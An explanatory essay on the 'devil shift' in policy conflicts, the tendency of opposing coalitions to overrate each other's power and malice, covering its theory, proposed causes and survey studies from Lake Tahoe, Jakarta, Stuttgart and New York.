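# The devil shift: how opposing policy coalitions misjudge each other's power and motives

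## What the devil shift is and the theory of policy-making it comes from

The devil shift is the tendency of people in a policy conflict to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they really are. Paul Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin named it in 1987, in a study of land-use policy at Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border.

Swedish policy on large carnivores is a simple example of the pattern. Since 2009, committees in each of Sweden's 21 regions have brought together hunters, conservationists, farmers, foresters and local politicians to deal with hunting arrangements and compensation where bears, wolves, lynx, wolverines and golden eagles live. *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020) uses a 2013 survey of about 305 committee members, 62 percent of whom replied. Members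 ticked the interests they thought had the most power over Swedish carnivore policy, and could tick more than one. In the north, 86 percent of the hunting coalition ticked nature conservation and only 38 percent ticked hunting. In the conservation coalition, 89 percent ticked hunting and nobody ticked conservation. The pattern was the same in central and southern Sweden.

These groups are small (the 89 percent is eight people out of nine), but the differences are large. Each side thought the other was more powerful, and they can't both have been right. The survey doesn't show who was wrong. If hunters really did dominate Swedish carnivore policy, the conservationists were correct and only the hunters had misjudged their opponents. Nilsson and colleagues count any such difference between the coalitions as a devil shift, which is looser than the strict definition.

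### The two dimensions

The strict definition needs a comparison with fact. Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with bad guys*, wrote it as two inequalities. Take an actor *a* in one coalition and an actor *b* in an opposing one. There is a devil shift if either of these holds:

- **Power dimension:** the power that *a* thinks *b* has > the power *b* really has
- **Malice dimension:** the distance *a* sees between their policy beliefs > the real distance between them

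They use Max Weber's definition of power, roughly the chance of getting one's way despite resistance. The right-hand side of each inequality is the benchmark, the measure of opponents' actual power or beliefs against which a researcher compares the perception. Measuring this benchmark is most of the difficulty in studying the devil shift. It is easy to ask people what they think of their opponents, but hard to find out how powerful those opponents are, and harder still to find out what they actually want.

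Researchers agree less about how to measure malice than about how to measure power. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin looked at whether people questioned the legitimacy of their opponents' motives and the reasonableness of their behaviour. Fischer and colleagues speak of opponents seeming "more evil" than they are, but they measure exaggerated disagreement. Disagreement is easier to check than malice, because a researcher can ask both sides what they want and compare the answers. But people can exaggerate a disagreement without seeing malice in their opponents. A trade unionist might think the employers' association is further from her position on pensions than it is, and still believe that the people who run it are honest.

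*Persistently Biased* (Leong, 2015), a study of the opposition to water privatisation in Jakarta, describes a relative version of the power dimension, in which a coalition underestimates its own resources compared with those of its opponents. A group could fit that description by underrating itself, even if it judged its opponents accurately.

### The advocacy coalition framework

The devil shift is part of a larger theory, the advocacy coalition framework, which Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s. According to Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, the two were unhappy with the textbook picture of policy moving through a cycle of stages because it doesn't explain what causes what. They also wanted a more realistic model of people than the rational actor of microeconomics. The framework is still widely used. Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025),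 in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, collected eleven new case studies along with proposals for revising it.

The theory's basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one issue in one territory. This includes officials, legislators, companies, campaign groups, scientists, consultants and journalists. Swedish carnivore policy can be treated as one subsystem, though Nilsson and colleagues treat it as three, one each for the northern, central and southern management areas.

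Within a subsystem, people form advocacy coalitions, whose members share beliefs about the policy and coordinate to turn those beliefs into law or practice. People who agree but never work together aren't a coalition, and neither are people who cooperate on one vote for unrelated reasons. Members can come from different professions. The Swedish hunting coalitions of 2013, for example, included politicians, farmers, foresters, fishery representatives and a few people from the police. Weible and Nohrstedt report that subsystems usually contain between one and five coalitions, and that sometimes one dominates for long periods with little or no organised opposition.

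Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted beliefs into three layers. The deepest are general values that a person applies to every subject. Above them are policy core beliefs, which concern the subsystem as a whole: how serious the problem is, what causes it and who should deal with it. In Swedish carnivore policy, these include whether the animals are under threat and whether national or regional authorities should manage them. The third layer is secondary beliefs about details. The policy core holds a coalition together, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up many secondary beliefs before admitting a weakness in it. They also expected allies and opponents to stay much the same for a decade or so when core beliefs are in dispute. The evidence for this stability is mixed, since some studies find members defecting. Where coalitions do remain stable, opponents have years to form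 a picture of each other.

People have limited time and attention, so they also use their beliefs to filter information, and they tend to accept what fits and discount what doesn't. Two coalitions can read the same report and disagree more afterwards. People filter information about their opponents in the same way. A concession might be a sign of good faith or a manoeuvre, but someone who already distrusts the other side will probably see a manoeuvre. Sabatier and his co-authors traced the devil shift to this kind of filtering and to people's tendency to remember defeats more vividly than victories.

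In the framework, the devil shift also helps to explain how coalitions hold together. Campaigning takes time and money, and each member would be better off letting others do it. Weible and Nohrstedt give three reasons why coalitions form anyway. Shared beliefs make coordination easier, and members can choose to coordinate only loosely. The third reason, which applies in heated conflicts, is the devil shift. People who overestimate the threat from their opponents also overestimate the harm that would come from doing nothing, so the error may be quite useful to their coalition even though it damages the policy process.

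The framework also describes how policy changes. In a conference paper, Nohrstedt and Weible list four routes: external shocks, internal shocks, negotiated agreements and learning. An external shock is an event that starts outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government, while an internal shock starts inside it. Shocks can draw public attention and money to an issue, or replace the officials in charge of it. They can also open or close venues (the legislatures, courts, agencies and ballots where decisions happen), and they sometimes shake the dominant coalition's beliefs. A shock gives coalitions an opportunity, but somebody still has to recruit the new supporters or bring the lawsuit. Coalitions also interpret the shock through the same filters as everything else.

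Although the devil shift is part of the theory, researchers rarely studied it for a long time. In 2015, Fischer and colleagues could cite only a handful of empirical studies, and in 2020, Nilsson and colleagues still complained that most writers assumed its causes without investigating them.

### What it does to bargaining

Lake Tahoe was a natural place to come up with the idea because people had fought over development there for years. California and Nevada had shared a regional planning agency at the lake since 1969, and property owners and local politicians had opposed it from the start. In the 1980s environmentalists won a court injunction against new construction around the lake (High Country News, 1997). The director of the main local conservation group told the paper that it had been one of the most bitter environmental battles in the country.

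As Fischer and colleagues summarise it, Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin's argument starts from the premise that a group in such a fight must judge its adversaries' goals and resources accurately to choose the right strategy (negotiate, litigate, wait, mobilise supporters).

Suppose hunters and conservationists are negotiating over how many wolves a region should have. The hunters would accept up to 60 and the conservationists would accept 50 or more, so a deal at 55 would suit both. But if the hunters believe the conservationists will never accept fewer than 100, they have no reason to offer 55. Because they never make that offer, they never see the conservationists accept it, which would have corrected their mistake.

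Misjudging an opponent's power has a different effect. Suppose the hunters understand the conservationists' goals but overrate the conservationists' chance of winning in court. Taken alone, that error makes the hunters more likely to settle, even on poor terms, because the alternative looks worse than it is. But it could also lead them to spend heavily on a campaign against a mostly imaginary threat. Which of these happens probably depends on what they believe about the other side's intentions. People may settle with a strong opponent they think is reasonable, but they tend to fight one they think is out to destroy them.

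Fischer and colleagues, like Nilsson and colleagues, treat the devil shift as a single obstacle to compromise. That seems right when coalitions exaggerate both their opponents' power and their disagreement with them, or the disagreement alone. It is much less obvious when they exaggerate only the power, so it matters which error a study has found. The 1987 article also described a vicious circle in which conflict and misperception reinforce each other. If so, even a modest initial error could grow.

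### What counts as a devil shift and what doesn't

Only one of the four possible cases on the power dimension is a devil shift. People often use the term more loosely, for any case of political opponents thinking badly of each other.

| | Seen as strong | Seen as weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Opponent is strong** | Accurate. Fear of this opponent is justified. | Underestimation, the opposite error. |
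| **Opponent is weak** | **Devil shift** | Accurate. |

The table is a simplification because power comes in degrees. Believing that a strong opponent is invincible is also a devil shift. Fischer and colleagues account for this by subtracting an opponent's real power from its perceived power. A positive result is a devil shift, and a negative one means that people underrate their opponents. The Swedish survey places each coalition's view of the other in the table's left-hand column, but doesn't show which row it belongs in.

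Likewise, some opponents do have bad motives, and distrusting them is not a devil shift. A campaigner who suspects a company of hiding test results may be correct, however hostile the suspicion sounds. Dislike isn't a devil shift by itself either, because it needn't involve a mistake of fact. A conservationist can detest the hunting lobby and still judge its influence and aims accurately.

Real disagreement is easy to confuse with the malice dimension, since both look like conflict. Two coalitions may want incompatible things and know it. Only the amount by which they overestimate their disagreement counts as a devil shift. Better information about the other side could reduce that overestimate but would not reduce the real disagreement. It might even worsen the conflict, if it showed that the opponents wanted exactly what everyone feared.

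People also exaggerate their opponents' power on purpose. Fischer and colleagues point out that parties and interest groups have good reason to do this, because it keeps members united and gets them to act. A fundraiser who writes that the other side is about to win may know that it isn't. In that case the fundraiser doesn't misperceive the other side's power, though people who read the letter may start to.

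Some researchers study this kind of talk directly using the Narrative Policy Framework, a theory of how stories with heroes, villains and victims affect policy. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, list the devil shift among the strategies people use in telling such stories, and measure it by how far a group casts its opponents as villains compared with how far it casts itself as a hero. The measure needs no benchmark, so it is practical for large collections of press releases or speeches. But it captures what groups say, and a group that calls its opponents villains may be right about them or may not believe it.

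### The angel shift

Researchers have paired the devil shift with an opposite, the angel shift, in which a coalition exaggerates its own or its allies' virtue or influence, but they differ on the details. Vogeler and Bandelow (2018), in *Mutual and Self Perceptions of Opposing Advocacy Coalitions*, call it the antonym of the devil shift and study it through how coalitions perceive motives and actions. Merry (2019) defines it as the glorification of one's own coalition in *Angels versus Devils*, an analysis of messages from American gun policy groups. Shanahan and colleagues say it occurs when a group stresses its ability to solve a problem and plays down the villains. The most recent use, in *Characterizing allies and opponents in gender policy debates* (2025), is broader and covers the emotions and beliefs that people ascribe to both allies and opponents.

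Calling the two shifts opposites is slightly misleading, because a group that thinks its opponents wicked will often think itself good. The shifts do conflict over power, since a coalition under the devil shift sees itself as the weaker party, at least in Leong's version, while one that exaggerates its own influence sees itself as the stronger. Merry deals with this by scoring characters separately as good or evil and as strong or weak, which allows for a group that presents itself as a good but weak "angel in distress".

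The choice of definition can change a result. Under Merry's definition, a campaign email that praises the sender's own side lavishly and attacks the opposition just as hard contains both an angel shift and a devil shift. Shanahan and colleagues put both shifts on a single scale, where the same email would fall near the middle and look like neither.

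## Why people in a policy conflict would misjudge their opponents

Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin took their explanations of the devil shift from cognitive psychology, with one argument for why people overrate their opponents' power and another for why they judge their opponents' motives too harshly. Other explanations concern how people read evidence, what organisations need from their members, and how groups form.

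### Remembered defeats

According to the argument about power, people remember their defeats more vividly than their victories, and, as Fischer and colleagues put it, most political actors lose more often than they win. Someone who has spent years in a dispute therefore remembers many of her own failures and her opponents' successes, and she overestimates her opponents' power.

Only the premise about memory explains why a coalition would misjudge its opponents' strength, since a coalition that usually loses is right to think its opponents are stronger. Suppose two coalitions have fought ten disputes, and people remember all of their defeats but only half of their victories.

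| Disputes lost out of ten | Defeats as a share of remembered disputes | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% | 8 points |
| 4 | 57% | 17 points |
| 6 | 75% | 15 points |
| 9 | 95% | 5 points |

If one side lost six disputes and the other lost four, both would remember losing most of them. Each would then call the other side stronger, as the Swedish hunters and conservationists did.

On the example's assumptions, a coalition overestimates its opponents' power most when the two sides are evenly matched. A coalition that nearly always wins makes a smaller error, as one might expect, but so does one that nearly always loses, because its opponents really are about as powerful as it thinks.

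Most participants in a policy conflict may lose more often than they win. Eawag, the institute where Fischer worked, attributes this to democracy in its summary of the Swiss research, *Politicians’ distorted perceptions* (2016), but doesn't explain further. It could happen, even though one side's loss is usually the other's gain, if most proposals fail, whoever makes them. A group that asks for ten changes and gets two has eight defeats, and its opponents may have eight of their own. Many of these failures will be due to tight budgets or a crowded legislative agenda. If the group blames its opponents for them, it will overrate their power even if it remembers every win and loss accurately.

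Researchers usually trace the vivid memory of defeat to loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain decisions under risk. The University of Florida's *Prospect Theory* (2021) attributes people's caution when one option is a sure gain partly to this asymmetry.

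Prospect theory describes how people value outcomes, which doesn't by itself imply anything about how powerful they think their opponents are. A gambler, for example, can hate losing and still keep an exact count of her losses. To get from loss aversion to the devil shift, you also have to assume that people remember the most painful events best, that they judge how often they lose by how easily defeats come to mind, and that they attribute their defeats to their opponents' strength rather than to bad luck or their own mistakes. These assumptions are plausible, but they need their own evidence. Weible and Nohrstedt carefully describe the memory for losses as an assumption that the framework borrows from prospect theory. *Exploring the eternal struggle* (Kuenzler, Vogeler and colleagues, 2024), a study of French and German debates about farm animals, calls this memory for losses a key finding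 of prospect theory, which seems too strong.

There is little direct evidence on how winners see losers. Fischer and colleagues predicted that people would exaggerate the power and wickedness of powerful actors because those actors are more visible, but this prediction doesn't cover how powerful actors see others. Kuenzler and colleagues review studies of whether losing coalitions use the devil shift more than winning ones in their public statements. Some studies found that they do, one found no significant difference, and another found the opposite of what the theory predicts. The results may be mixed partly because it's hard to say who has won. A coalition can lose a vote and still gain publicity and supporters for the next one.

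### Self-image and the cost of losing

The argument about malice starts from cognitive balance, the idea that people are uncomfortable with attitudes that clash and tend to change one to fit the others. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin argued that people find it hard to think well of both themselves and their opponents.

Suppose a farmer who considers herself fair and sensible campaigns against a conservation group. If she believes its members are fair and sensible too, she has to explain why they want the opposite of what she wants. She might decide that she is wrong or that the question is harder than she thought, but it is more comfortable to decide that something is wrong with them. If this explanation is right, the effect should be strongest in people who are most invested in their position. Consistent with this, Vogeler and Bandelow found that the radicalness of people's policy beliefs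 was the best predictor of mutual misperception in a German infrastructure dispute.

Fischer and colleagues note that the winners of a political conflict can often harm the losers, and that this makes the losers think even worse of the winners' beliefs and motives. A landowner at Lake Tahoe who couldn't build on her plot because of the court injunction had a reason to resent the environmentalists, however good their intentions were. This predicts that losers will think worse of winners than winners think of losers.

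Neither argument fully explains why people see their opponents as malicious. The farmer could also restore her balance by deciding that the conservationists are misinformed, or that their lobbyist is only doing a job. Fischer and colleagues also measured the distance between positions, and it isn't obvious why a low opinion of people's character would make anyone misjudge their position on, for example, the right number of wolves.

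### Reading the evidence

Biased assimilation, the filtering of evidence through one's beliefs, can lead more directly to distrust. In *according to my professor, anyway* (2008), a post on the blog From the archives, one of Sabatier's students described how he taught the concept. In the student's example, people read ten statements against their position and, when asked how many there were, guess seven or eight.

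In a long conflict, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Each side sees the evidence against its position as weaker than it is.
2. The other side keeps drawing firm conclusions from that evidence.
3. Since the evidence seems too weak to support those conclusions, the people drawing them seem to be exaggerating or lying.

The last step depends on people assuming, usually without saying so, that their opponents have seen the same evidence and can understand it. Otherwise ignorance would explain the disagreement just as well as dishonesty. So if biased assimilation is an important cause, people should be more suspicious of the other side's scientists, lawyers and officials, who can be expected to understand the evidence, than of its ordinary supporters.

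Biased assimilation should also have more effect where the evidence is open to interpretation. Weible and Nohrstedt list a related hypothesis, that opposing coalitions learn from each other more easily on problems with accepted quantitative data and theory. By that reasoning, a dispute about how fast a lake is losing its clarity should produce less distrust than one about whether a new law will change how people behave.

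### What organisations gain from a frightening enemy

The leaders of a coalition have their own reasons to exaggerate. Fischer and colleagues point out that interest groups have to defend their members' beliefs while competing with other groups for money and sometimes for survival. Political parties want votes as well as policies. Supporters blame both when things go badly, and both can excuse a defeat by pointing to a powerful enemy. Government agencies have less need of that excuse because they don't recruit members, usually take moderate positions, and suffer fewer serious defeats.

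Fischer and colleagues therefore expected the devil shift to affect parties and interest groups more than officials. Such a difference would be weak evidence for the organisational motive in particular, because it could also arise if officials have fewer serious defeats to remember.

*Polarization Entrepreneurs* describes political actors who gain from conflict itself. They use a dispute to strengthen their ideological base, extend their influence into other policy areas or win elections, and don't aim to resolve it. An accurate picture of their opponents would be of little use to them. Groups that are losing in one venue also have a motive to widen the conflict. They may go venue shopping, taking the dispute wherever they have the best chance of winning. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work in which this strategy includes labelling opponents as enemies, and they expected a stronger devil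 shift where there is more venue shopping.

If an organisation exaggerates its opponent's power too much, its members may give up because the enemy looks unbeatable. Exaggerating the opponent's wickedness doesn't carry this risk. A fundraiser would probably do best by describing an enemy who is thoroughly bad and strong enough to be dangerous, but who will lose if people donate soon. If so, incentives should lead organisations to exaggerate their opponents' malice more than their power.

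### Sincere belief or rhetoric

The psychological arguments predict that people sincerely misjudge their opponents. The organisational argument needs only leaders who say things they don't believe.

People can come to believe their own side's rhetoric about opponents. Somer-Topcu and Tavits (2020) argue that when a party misstates a rival's position, its own supporters are likely to believe it, while the rival's supporters and independents may ignore it. The people who already dislike the rival then end up with the least accurate idea of what it wants. Talking mainly to allies probably makes this worse. According to *Attitudes, Advocacy and Polarization*, an article on American public policy, strong attitudes distort how people think about the other side, and people are much more likely to develop such attitudes when they talk with like-minded people.

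*The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) reports experiments suggesting that Americans' mistaken beliefs about who supports each party are sincere, and not just a way of expressing dislike in a survey. The participants were members of the public, however, and professional lobbyists may know their opponents much better.

Comparing leaders' public statements with their answers to a confidential survey could separate the two explanations. If the devil shift is only rhetoric, leaders' confidential answers should be fairly accurate, even if their followers' are not. If leaders make the same mistakes in confidence, then either the psychological arguments are right or the leaders have come to believe the claims in their fundraising letters.

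### Shared beliefs or shared identity

The advocacy coalition framework attributes these misjudgments to shared beliefs. Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, starts instead from group membership. As Nilsson and colleagues describe it, people sort the world into social groups, identify with one, compare it with the others, and then try to set it apart, which raises their self-esteem.

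Two biases follow: people see their own group as superior, and they see the members of other groups as more alike than they are. The second bias could explain why people exaggerate disagreement. If a hunter thinks all conservationists are alike and remembers one from the news who wants to ban all hunting, he'll assume that the moderate ones on his regional committee want that too.

The two theories make different predictions about people whose beliefs don't match their group. For example, a hunter who agrees with the conservationists about wolves should see them fairly accurately if beliefs are the cause, but misjudge them much as other hunters do if identity is. The Swedish survey supports the belief explanation, since Nilsson and colleagues found a more pronounced devil shift when they grouped people by belief than by identity. Beliefs and identity are hard to separate completely, because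 people who campaign together for years come to feel like a group, and members of a group come to agree.

Social identity theory also explains exaggerated beliefs about opponents' malice better than exaggerated beliefs about their power. If people want to feel that their own group is superior, you'd expect them to overrate its strength, not that of its opponents. Seeing oneself as the underdog can be flattering too, but the theory would then also have to explain why weakness seems virtuous.

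### The vicious circle

None of these causes has to be very strong if the resulting errors reinforce themselves, in the vicious circle the 1987 article described. Nilsson and colleagues add that the devil shift hardens the boundaries between coalitions and makes it more difficult for them to communicate. The circle has three links, each of which might break.

1. **Misperception reduces contact.** There seems little point in meeting people you think are dishonest. But they may meet anyway if they can't get what they want elsewhere. Leach and Sabatier (2005), in *To Trust an Adversary*, studied long face-to-face negotiations over watersheds in California and Washington. Trust was higher where there was a political stalemate, and where the groups were small and stable and had clear rules for making decisions. It was lower where people had other venues to go to.
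2. **Less contact means worse information.** Coalitions that don't talk learn about each other from allies, press releases and court filings. Policy brokers, people whose main concern is to keep the conflict within limits and find a reasonable solution, can carry better information between them. Eawag suggests that officials are well placed to do this because they are used to dealing with all sides.
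3. **Worse information increases misperception.** People fill the gaps with what they already suspect. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought that a forum could help if it was prestigious enough to make professionals from both sides attend and if professional norms governed the discussion, so that a claim about the other side's position would have to survive a challenge from someone who holds it.

A circle like this may eventually stop getting worse. Suppose each side starts by overrating the other's power by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each round of reduced contact adds half as much error as the round before. The total error then levels off near 20 points. If each round instead adds as much as the last, the error keeps growing until the two sides have no contact left to lose. Nobody has measured which pattern is closer to what happens in real conflicts.

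The link between contact and information is also doubtful. Negotiators have reasons to hide how far they would compromise, so a meeting can confirm both sides' worst fears. Leach and Sabatier found no relationship, or a negative one, between trust and how many voluntary associations people belonged to, so knowing more people doesn't seem to be enough to build trust. Trust depended more on whether participants thought the negotiations were fair and legitimate than on these memberships or even a record of reaching agreements. Leach and Sabatier also found more trust where there was no devil shift, but distrust could as easily cause the devil shift as result from it.

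Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected coalitions to learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, because they don't pay attention when it is low and are too busy defending themselves when it is high. The studies that Weible and Nohrstedt review give mixed results on how often coalitions learn from each other and on whether professional forums help.

The vicious circle also implies that the devil shift should be worse in old conflicts. Fischer and colleagues expected more of it in disputes between left and right over the economy, where the coalitions have opposed each other for decades, than on newer issues, where people don't yet know exactly who their adversaries are or what they want. But people in a new conflict may misjudge their opponents just as badly because they know so little about them, though their errors would be less consistently in one direction.

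## Surveys of single conflicts: Lake Tahoe, Jakarta, Stuttgart and New York

Much of the early evidence for the devil shift comes from studies that asked the people in a single bitter dispute about each other. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin studied a dispute at Lake Tahoe, Leong one in Jakarta, and Vogeler and Bandelow one in Stuttgart. Katz's *The Space Between* (2018) examined the dispute in New York over hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which extracts gas by forcing liquid into rock at high pressure. Only two of these studies tested whether people misjudged both their opponents' power and their motives.

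| Study | Dispute | Power dimension | Malice dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin | Land use at Lake Tahoe | Mixed results | Clear support |
| Leong | Water privatisation in Jakarta | Support, from one side only | Support, from one side only |
| Vogeler and Bandelow | A railway station in Stuttgart | Not studied | Both sides misjudged each other, radicals most |
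| Katz | Fracking in New York | Misjudgment was widespread | Not studied |

### Lake Tahoe

The 1987 article drew on a 1984 survey of participants in Lake Tahoe policy. In *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, Weible and Sabatier (2009) reused the survey answers to see whether the coalitions' beliefs had converged.

Judging by two later papers, the study that introduced the devil shift found clear support for only half of it. According to Fischer and colleagues, people wrongly questioned their opponents' motives and conduct, as the theory predicted, but the results on opponents' influence over land-use policy were mixed. Nilsson and colleagues also report that the study only partly supported the claim about power.

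The findings on power and motives may have differed because anyone at the lake could see who had won an injunction or a vote on the planning board, while nobody could see motives, which left people freer to imagine them.

But it is also harder to show that people are wrong about motives. When each side calls the other stronger, as in the Swedish survey, they can't both be right, but when each side calls the other dishonest, they can. A finding about malice therefore depends more heavily on its benchmark, and no benchmark for motives is very good:

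- **How a group sees itself.** Most groups think well of their own motives, so they'll seem misunderstood even when their opponents see them accurately.
- **How neutral participants see the group.** In a bitter dispute there may not be many of them. At Lake Tahoe even the planning agency was a party to the conflict.
- **What the group does.** A lawsuit against new construction is consistent with a sincere wish to protect the lake and also with a wish to keep newcomers out.

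Some of the distrust at Lake Tahoe was probably mistaken, since it would be surprising if everyone's motives were as bad as their opponents thought. It's much harder to say how much of it was mistaken.

### Jakarta

*Anti‐Privatisation Debates, Opaque Rules and ‘Privatised’ Water Services Provision* (Al 'Afghani, 2012) describes how privatisation dominated the debate about water in Indonesia at the time. Opponents had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the Water Law, and the court had refused. In Jakarta, private companies supplied water under a concession, a contract that lets a company run a public service for a fixed period.

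Leong studied the groups that opposed this arrangement using Q methodology, a technique for finding out which distinct points of view exist on a subject. It usually works like this:

1. The researcher collects statements that people make about the subject and chooses a set that covers the range of opinion.
2. Each respondent sorts the statements from "most disagree" to "most agree". Only a few statements can go in each position, so nobody can strongly agree with everything.
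3. The researcher calculates how closely each respondent's ranking matches everyone else's.
4. A statistical technique called factor analysis puts respondents with similar rankings into groups, and the researcher works out what view each group has in common.

In ordinary survey analysis, researchers look for questions that tend to get similar answers. Q methodology looks for people who give similar answers. Here is an invented example with five statements and three opponents of privatisation, who each use every position from −2 to +2 once:

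| Statement | Ani | Budi | Citra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The companies care only about profit | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| The companies are too powerful to fight | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| The government can't control the companies | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| The city should run the water supply itself | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Service has improved since privatisation | −2 | −2 | −2 |

*D* is the sum of the squared differences between two people's scores on each statement. With these five positions, the correlation between their rankings is 1 − *D*/20, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Ani and Budi differ by one point on two statements, so *D* is 2 and their correlation is 0.9. For Ani and Citra, *D* is 18 and the correlation is 0.1. Ani and Budi therefore belong in one group and Citra in another, although all three oppose privatisation.

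Leong found seven groups in the anti-privatisation camp whose members ranked statements alike, and called them discourse coalitions. They are looser than advocacy coalitions because their members need not work together.

Leong reports that these groups showed both parts of the devil shift. They underestimated their own resources compared with their opponents', and they exaggerated how unreasonable their opponents were. They also had three devils, which Leong calls the profiteer, the Goliath and the ineffectual governor. The profiteer fits the malice dimension and the Goliath fits the power dimension. The ineffectual governor is harder to place because its fault is weakness, while the devil shift is supposed to make opponents look strong. The three still make sense together, because a greedy company can overcharge its customers if it is powerful and the government can't stop it.

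Leong uses this combination to explain why rational people would go on believing unreasonable things about their opponents. In Leong's account, the three beliefs make a strong story when people hold them together. Such a story would also be hard to disprove. If the company published accounts showing a modest profit, the belief in the profiteer might weaken, but the beliefs in the Goliath and the ineffectual governor would remain.

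All seven groups were on the same side, so the study cannot show whether the companies and officials misjudged their critics just as badly. One-sided evidence also makes it hard to separate exaggeration from accurate complaint, since campaign groups may well have fewer resources than companies that hold a contract to supply a capital city.

The portrayal of the governor as ineffectual, at least, had some basis in fact. Al 'Afghani found a major lack of regulation of private companies in Indonesia's water sector. He attributes this to a debate so polarised that the authorities hesitated to regulate. If he is right, the fight over privatisation helped to produce the weak government that opponents of privatisation complained about. In the vicious circle described in the 1987 article, conflict makes people's perceptions less accurate, but in Jakarta it may have made this one more accurate.

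Researchers using Q methodology normally choose respondents for the variety of their views and don't try to make the sample representative. The seven groups therefore show which views existed among opponents of privatisation, but not how many people held each one.

### Stuttgart

Vogeler and Bandelow studied both sides of the dispute over Stuttgart 21, a project to replace the city's rail terminus with an underground through station. *Wutbürger für immer* ("Enraged citizens forever"), a German article on public anger about the project between 2011 and 2015, describes it as the largest and most controversial infrastructure project in Germany in recent years. People associated the protests with events such as the demolition of the old station's north wing.

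Vogeler and Bandelow studied how each coalition saw itself and its opponents, so they covered both the malice dimension and the angel shift, but not power. Studying both views is useful because a difference between them can come from a coalition judging its opponents too harshly or itself too favorably.

Suppose the project's supporters rate its opponents' honesty at 3 out of 10, while the opponents rate their own at 9. There is a gap of 6 points, but its meaning depends on how honest the opponents really are:

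| Opponents' real honesty | Devil shift by supporters | Angel shift by opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 6 points | None |
| 6 | 3 points | 3 points |
| 3 | None | 6 points |

The survey answers would be the same in all three cases. They would show that somebody was wrong, but not whether the supporters judged the opponents too harshly or the opponents judged themselves too favorably.

The finding that radical beliefs best predicted misperception comes from a multivariate analysis, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with misperception while holding the others constant. Moderates tended to have a less distorted view of their opponents. This result is useful even without a perfect benchmark, because if radicals and moderates in one coalition disagree about the same opponents' motives, they can't all be right. The radicals could in principle be the accurate ones, but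 then the moderates would have to be judging their opponents too generously.

It also means that a coalition's average can be misleading. Two coalitions whose members mostly distrust each other might still reach an agreement if they sent moderates to negotiate. But the people willing to spend years campaigning for or against a railway station are probably not the most moderate on either side.

Vogeler and Bandelow also found that participants shared their core beliefs about the policy with most of the people in their personal lives. This fits the idea that people learn about their opponents second-hand, from friends who dislike them too. But if nearly everyone in a conflict has like-minded friends, having such friends can't explain why some people misjudge their opponents more than others do. Testing the idea would require comparing them with people whose friends disagree about the project,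 and there may be few of them.

The best predictor concerned the project itself, not general values. Vogeler and Bandelow still recommend that later studies examine participants' deepest values more systematically. Someone could take a radical position on a station because of its cost, for example, or because they distrust large companies and the state in general. The second person seems more likely to see bad motives everywhere.

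### New York

New York had stopped issuing permits for gas drilling that used fracking. State of the Planet (2014), Columbia University's environmental news site, called this a de facto moratorium that had left the state in some uncertainty. Meanwhile, towns passed their own restrictions. According to CLOSUP (2015), a policy research centre at the University of Michigan, Dryden banned drilling through its zoning laws, an energy company challenged the ban, and the state's highest court upheld it in June 2014. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration later banned fracking statewide.

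Katz surveyed policy actors in this dispute. Researchers on a Sloan Foundation study of the same conflict defined policy actors as people who regularly try to influence fracking policy, whether they work in government, industry, academia or campaign groups. They follow the subject closely, so if they misjudge each other's influence, it is probably not from lack of interest.

Katz developed a measure of both the degree and the direction of each person's error, which means that it can register underestimates as well as exaggeration. She applied it to allies as well as opponents. To see why that matters, imagine that environmental groups and gas companies both really have an influence of 6 out of 10, and that three gas lobbyists rate them as follows:

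| | Environmental groups (opponents) | Gas companies (allies) | What the lobbyist gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbyist A | 9 | 4 | Thinks the opponents are far stronger |
| Lobbyist B | 9 | 9 | Thinks everyone is influential |
| Lobbyist C | 4 | 9 | Thinks the allies are far stronger |

If a survey asked only about opponents, A and B would look identical. But B doesn't think the gas companies are losing to a stronger enemy, and may just believe that lobbying works. A sees a gap of 5 points where there is none, and has the most reason to be afraid. C's error is as large as A's but in the opposite direction, which is an angel shift about power.

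Misperceptions of relative influence were common in New York and were most strongly associated with having experienced a policy loss and holding relatively extreme beliefs. The link with losing is some of the most direct support for the explanation based on remembered defeats.

There are other ways to read this link, however. A defeat is evidence of the winner's strength, so a lobbyist who sees the environmental groups as more powerful after losing to them has learned something, even if he then overestimates them. Causation could also run the other way. While the moratorium lasted, the gas industry couldn't drill and its opponents had no permanent ban, so either side could have felt it was losing. If respondents decide for themselves whether they have lost, those who think their opponents are very powerful may be quicker to call a stalemate a defeat.

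The result on extreme beliefs agrees with the one from Stuttgart, although Katz studied influence and Vogeler and Bandelow studied motives and actions. It is the most convincing result from these four conflicts because different researchers found a similar pattern in two countries, in disputes about quite different things. One reason for caution is that some people choose the ends of the scale whatever the question. They would seem both extreme in their beliefs and harsh about their opponents, even if the two were unrelated. Asking about allies also helps here, because people with this habit should give their allies extreme ratings as well.

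### Cause, change and accuracy

Extreme beliefs and misperception are correlated in Stuttgart and New York, but a survey taken once can't show which came first. Radicals may judge their opponents more harshly because they have more to lose by thinking well of them, or people may become radical because they think their opponents are dishonest. Something else, such as a local newspaper that attacks the other side every week, could also cause both.

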